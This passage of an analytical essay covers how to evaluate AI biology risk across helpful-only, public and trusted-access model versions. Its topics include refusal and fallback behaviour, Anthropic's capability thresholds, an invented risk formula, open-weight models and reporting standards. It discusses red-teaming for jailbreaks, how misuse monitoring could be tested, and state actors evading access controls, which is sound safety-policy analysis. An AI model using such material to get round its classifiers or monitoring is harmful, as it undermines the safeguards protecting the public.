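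*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) had no human participants and uses "uplift" to mean changes in benchmark results. It points out that neither Hong's nor Zhang's trial identifies which part of the access path changed an answer. Mahato added filters behind several commercial models. With Claude Opus, Anthropic's own refusals had already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between intervention rates on dual-use and harmless tasks. One filter reduced the gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged, but the complete system still intervened much more often on dual-use tasks, which made the filters look effective. To avoid crediting the wrong part, a human trial would have to record whether the model, a classifier or something else had blocked each request.

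The newest trial is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model. The 20-participant trial compared two models and apparently had no internet-only group. Without such a group, a trial can show which model helps people more, but not whether either helps more than a search engine would.

Anthropic is unusually well placed to run the full comparison because Fable and Mythos share the same weights. A trial that gave one group Fable and a second group Mythos with its biology classifiers off would isolate the effect of the classifiers and the fallback. Both models would still have refusal training, so measuring its effect would require a third group using a helpful-only model.

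## Which version answers which question about risk

No trial has yet compared all the versions, so readers have to work with results from one version at a time. Each version suits a different question about risk.

| Question | Version to test | How to test it | What the result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What could someone do with the weights if the safeguards failed or a thief took them? | Helpful-only model, or the final model with its classifiers off if it rarely refuses | Dangerous-capability evaluation with strong elicitation | Whether the public can get the same help |
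| What can an ordinary user obtain? | Public version | Safeguard evaluation by people who try hard to get past the safeguards | What the weights can do |
| What can a vetted user obtain? | Trusted-access version, with its monitoring on | Capability tests on an approved account, and tests of whether the company notices misuse | The risk from theft or from the public version |
| What do honest researchers lose? | Public version | Harmless and legitimate dual-use work, compared with the trusted-access version | How well the safeguards stop misuse |

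Testing what an ordinary user can obtain takes persistence, because an attacker who gets a refusal will try again. Outside testers spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which is reassuring, but ten determined people working 100 hours each would match that effort. Their task would also be easier, because each would need answers only to their own questions.

Testing what a vetted user can obtain also requires testing the company's monitoring. An evaluator could give someone an approved account, have them mix a few suspicious requests into ordinary laboratory work, and see how soon the company reacted. Nobody appears to have published such a test for biology.

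Counting refusals can overstate how much research loses. If Fable passes the vaccine researcher's question to an Opus model and the answer solves her problem, she has lost very little. But if the answer is wrong and she wastes a month on it, she is worse off than if she had been refused. Evaluators can tell these cases apart only by comparing the Opus model's answer with the one she would have got from Mythos.

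### From a capability threshold to a release

Companies first use these results to check whether a model without safeguards reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, and OpenAI also has two, High and Critical. Companies then decide whether the safeguards planned for each group of users are strong enough for a model that capable. If they consider the safeguards sufficient, they can still sell a model that has crossed a threshold.

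Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 is the best-documented example. The company's specialists wrote up the test results, colleagues commented on them, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell just short of CB-2.

Anthropic (2026) had revised the wording of CB-2 only two weeks earlier, on 26 May, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its thresholds and the protections that go with them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the old wording as focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold if it would let a well-resourced team take a novel weapon from design to deployment without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification,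 but the change may have affected the verdict on Mythos 5. Anthropic also concluded that the model could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and materially improve their chances of success, which seems closer to meeting the old wording than the new.

In the second step, Anthropic dealt with known weapons mostly with protections it already had. These include classifiers that block help with such weapons, controls on which customers are exempt from them, a bug bounty, plans for responding quickly to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic uses these narrow classifiers on all its recent frontier models.

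Anthropic gave Fable, the public version of Mythos 5, a much broader biology classifier because of the risk of novel weapons. It had decided that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but it thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Someone who knew only about the CB-2 decision would have expected Fable to be far less restricted.

The difference between known and novel weapons also helps explain the choice of fallback model. In the system card for Opus 5, which now answers the biology requests that Fable blocks, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities too. The vaccine researcher's question therefore still reaches a model that might help a novice make a known weapon. The fallback mainly keeps the strongest research abilities out of reach, while the narrow classifiers have to guard against known weapons.

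With all this in place, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from known weapons to be low but not negligible. It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low too, but significantly uncertain and higher than for any previous model. Part of the uncertainty concerns theft by a state, although Anthropic doesn't think states capable of it currently prioritize it.

Anthropic's process lets it analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the necessary protections, because the exact answer then matters less to the overall risk. That is reasonable for the public version, where safety depends mostly on the safeguards. It is harder to justify when assessing the risk of theft, because a thief would get the weights without the classifiers, and the danger would depend on exactly what the model could do.

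An assessment of a model's capabilities can also become outdated while its weights stay the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 invented citations and tended to lose track of constraints in long sessions, which were among the obstacles to getting expert-level help from it. Anthropic expects that better prompts and software could reduce both problems. thezvi expects someone to find a way to overcome the weaknesses of models like Mythos 5.2, and isn't convinced that Anthropic's tests would give advance warning.

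### Two mistaken conclusions

Claude Opus 5.5 is useful for examining two common mistakes, because the public version refuses a lot and the underlying model is very capable. In early November, the public version refused about 99% of SecureBio's hazardous prompts. Anthropic reports that with safeguards off, the model scored 82.6% on a protein-design test. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations, scored 79.1%.

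The 99% refusal rate is poor evidence that the chatbot is safe. The 82.6% score shows that the refusals hid a great deal of ability, although it measures protein design, which has many medical uses, and not weapons development. Anyone who stole the weights or got past the classifiers would have that ability, and a vetted customer with legitimate access could misuse it.

If skilled testers spend weeks trying and failing to get dangerous help through an ordinary account, the product is probably fairly safe in the hands of ordinary users at that time. The testers would also need to check the fallback model's answers, because if Opus 5 gives a useful answer to a blocked request, the attempt has succeeded.

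A high score for the unrestricted model also doesn't show that the public product is dangerous. Ordinary users of Opus 5.5 can't get everything the model did in the protein test simply by asking, because the classifiers are on.

A high score also usually reflects performance on one task, while causing harm takes many. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder whose rungs are money, skills, staff, materials and equipment. A model can add some of the rungs a person is missing. One more might be enough for a state laboratory, but a novice could gain several and still be far below the gate.

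In one of Anthropic's own exercises, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological scenario with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Each team included a biologist with a doctorate and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one. The uplift is a good reason to protect the weights, but it doesn't show that these teams could have carried out an attack, let alone that a Fable user could.

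### A simple model of risk by tier

To compare the risk from different groups of users, an evaluator needs more than a test score. Let *N* be the number of users and *m* the share who are malicious. Let *h* be the chance that a malicious user gets the help they want, and *d* the chance that the company detects and stops them in time. The expected number who get the help and go undetected is:

*N* × *m* × *h* × (1 − *d*)

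All the numbers below are invented.

| Tier | Users (*N*) | Malicious share (*m*) | Malicious users | Chance of getting help (*h*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Expected number who succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public version | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 2% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Trusted-access version | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1 | 80% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Public version with monitoring but nothing blocked | 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 | 90% | 30% | 6.3 |

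Blocking reduces the expected number of successes among public users from 6.3 to 0.14, a factor of 45. In this example, the trusted-access version carries less risk than the public version because vetting keeps the number of malicious people who have it very small, although each of them is 40 times as likely to get help.

That ranking depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If one vetted user in 5,000 were malicious instead of one in 50,000, the expected number for the trusted tier would be 0.4, nearly three times the public figure. The formula also treats everyone who gets help as equally dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 malicious public users could turn the help into a weapon, compared with one in 20 malicious vetted users, who have laboratories and training. With the numbers in the table, the trusted tier would then be about 14 times as risky as the public one.

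Companies know how many users they have, and they sometimes publish at least the rough size of a trusted tier. For example, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders had grown from about 50 organisations to about 200. Current tests only partly measure *h*, the chance that a person gets what they need after weeks of trying, because the published benchmarks mostly use single prompts and leave out trusted-access versions.

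No current test measures *m*, and it is hard to imagine one that could. The value of *d* is almost as hard to know, because a company can count only the people it catches. Anthropic's September report described five biology cases. If there were six such users in total, Anthropic caught 83% of them, but if there were 50, it caught 10%. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases involve state actors "who routinely evade our access controls", so the company probably doesn't think it catches nearly everyone. The undercover test described earlier could at least give a rough figure for *d*.

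Theft of the weights needs a separate estimate because the formula covers only customers. That estimate depends on the chance that someone will steal them, which capability and safeguard evaluations also don't measure.

The formula is therefore more useful for comparing choices than for estimating the total risk. Because the inputs multiply, halving *h* halves the result regardless of the share of malicious users. But that assumes people who can't get help from one model give up, when they may instead try another.

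### Do open-weight models make refusals pointless?

RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models and found that they were about as capable as frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. If that is right, someone Claude refuses to help can download another model, and the refusals mostly burden honest people like the vaccine researcher.

For an open-weight model, a high score without safeguards is strong evidence about the public product, because any capable user can remove the safeguards. Evaluators should therefore test these models with the safeguards off. Few developers seem to account for how open-weight models differ. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the evaluation practices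 they recommend, while most met none.

The effect of refusals by closed models depends on how many people could get equally good help elsewhere. In the example above, blocking prevents about 6.2 of the 6.3 expected successes. If 70% of the people refused could get the same help from an open-weight model, blocking would still prevent about 1.8. Refusals would prevent no successes only if open-weight models could give everyone equally good help.

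Open-weight models probably still trail the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, agrees with SecureBio that the lag is about four months, according to *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*. The gap is 8 points on Epoch's index of general capabilities, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimate uses a generous definition of catching up, so the real lag may be longer. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* estimates that the average lag is about three months and shrinking.

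Mythos 5 came close to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons in June 2026, so a four-month lag would have given governments only until about October to prepare for an open-weight equivalent. The lag in biology could be quite different from the lag on a general index. Still, the lag recurs with each new generation of models, and a government that learned in June what the strongest models could do would have some time to tighten checks on DNA orders.

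Another advantage of closed models is that developers can monitor their use. Anthropic could describe its five biology cases only because the users had gone through its servers. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, the developer has no such record.

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, points out that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. CSIS cites two trials that suggest how much the later steps matter. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models made no significant difference to whether participants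 completed the core tasks.

Ho and Berg point out that although virology laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, many people already have access to one, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on these barriers. Using the barriers to defend refusals is also awkward. If they stop most people who have a helpful open-weight model, they would also stop most people who had a helpful closed one, so refusals by closed models would matter less.

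Guerra's team recommends safeguards at every stage: managed access to information, screening of DNA and RNA orders, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond quickly to an attack and identify who was behind it. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state programme. She told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so there may be time to put these measures in place.

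The objection is strongest for questions that open-weight models already answer well. If a free model can correctly explain why the vaccine researcher's cultures are underperforming, a refusal from Fable slows her work and protects almost nobody. The objection is much weaker for long, difficult projects that only the best closed models can help with. Companies could hinder research less by checking what open-weight models can do and mainly blocking help that those models can't provide. They would have to repeat the check every few months.

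The objection is also a reason to pay more attention to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework covers cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but apparently not yet of open ones. If governments did the same in biology, they would review models whose safeguards still work but not open models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

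### What an evaluation report should state

Most of the confusion between versions would disappear if evaluators published a few basic facts with every score. The table shows example facts for the invented evaluator who asked 100 biology questions and got 45 answers.

| Item | Sample entry |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model | Version number; final weights as released |
| Access path | API, ordinary business account, no system prompt |
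| Date | 3 to 5 November 2026 |
| Safeguards | All on |
| Refusals | 55 of 100: 50 by a classifier, 5 by the model |
| Fallbacks | None; fallback switched off |
| Scoring of refusals | Left out of the main score |
| Result | 30 of 45 correct (67%); 30% to 85% if the refused questions are included |
| Elicitation | Highest effort setting, one attempt per question, no tools |

Without the refusal count, the 67% would look like a clear win over the experts' 40%.

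The date matters because companies change safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on 7 August. CSIS recommends that government agencies require a new assessment after any material change in a model's performance. For safeguard evaluations, a new classifier should count as such a change.

Anthropic already supplies some of these details for Mythos 5.2. Its benchmark table shows which scores belong to Mythos and which to Fable, which models ran without safeguards, and where a model ran below its highest effort setting. The table doesn't include refusal or fallback rates, so readers can see that Fable's safeguards affected a score but not how many questions they affected.

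A report on uplift also needs to describe the people the test is about, the help they already had and the scoring scale. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's 2025 trial with Claude Opus 4. The group with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold uplift, which implies a score of 125%. Without knowing whether scores could exceed 100%, readers couldn't tell whether any model could reach the threshold.

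Some secrecy is justified. A table of refusal rates by subject could show an attacker the subject the model refuses least, which is why Marshall and colleagues left one theme unnamed. An overall refusal rate, a date or a note that the classifiers were off would help an attacker very little. Ho and Berg found that companies often left out similarly harmless details, including how much effort went into elicitation and who did the red-teaming.
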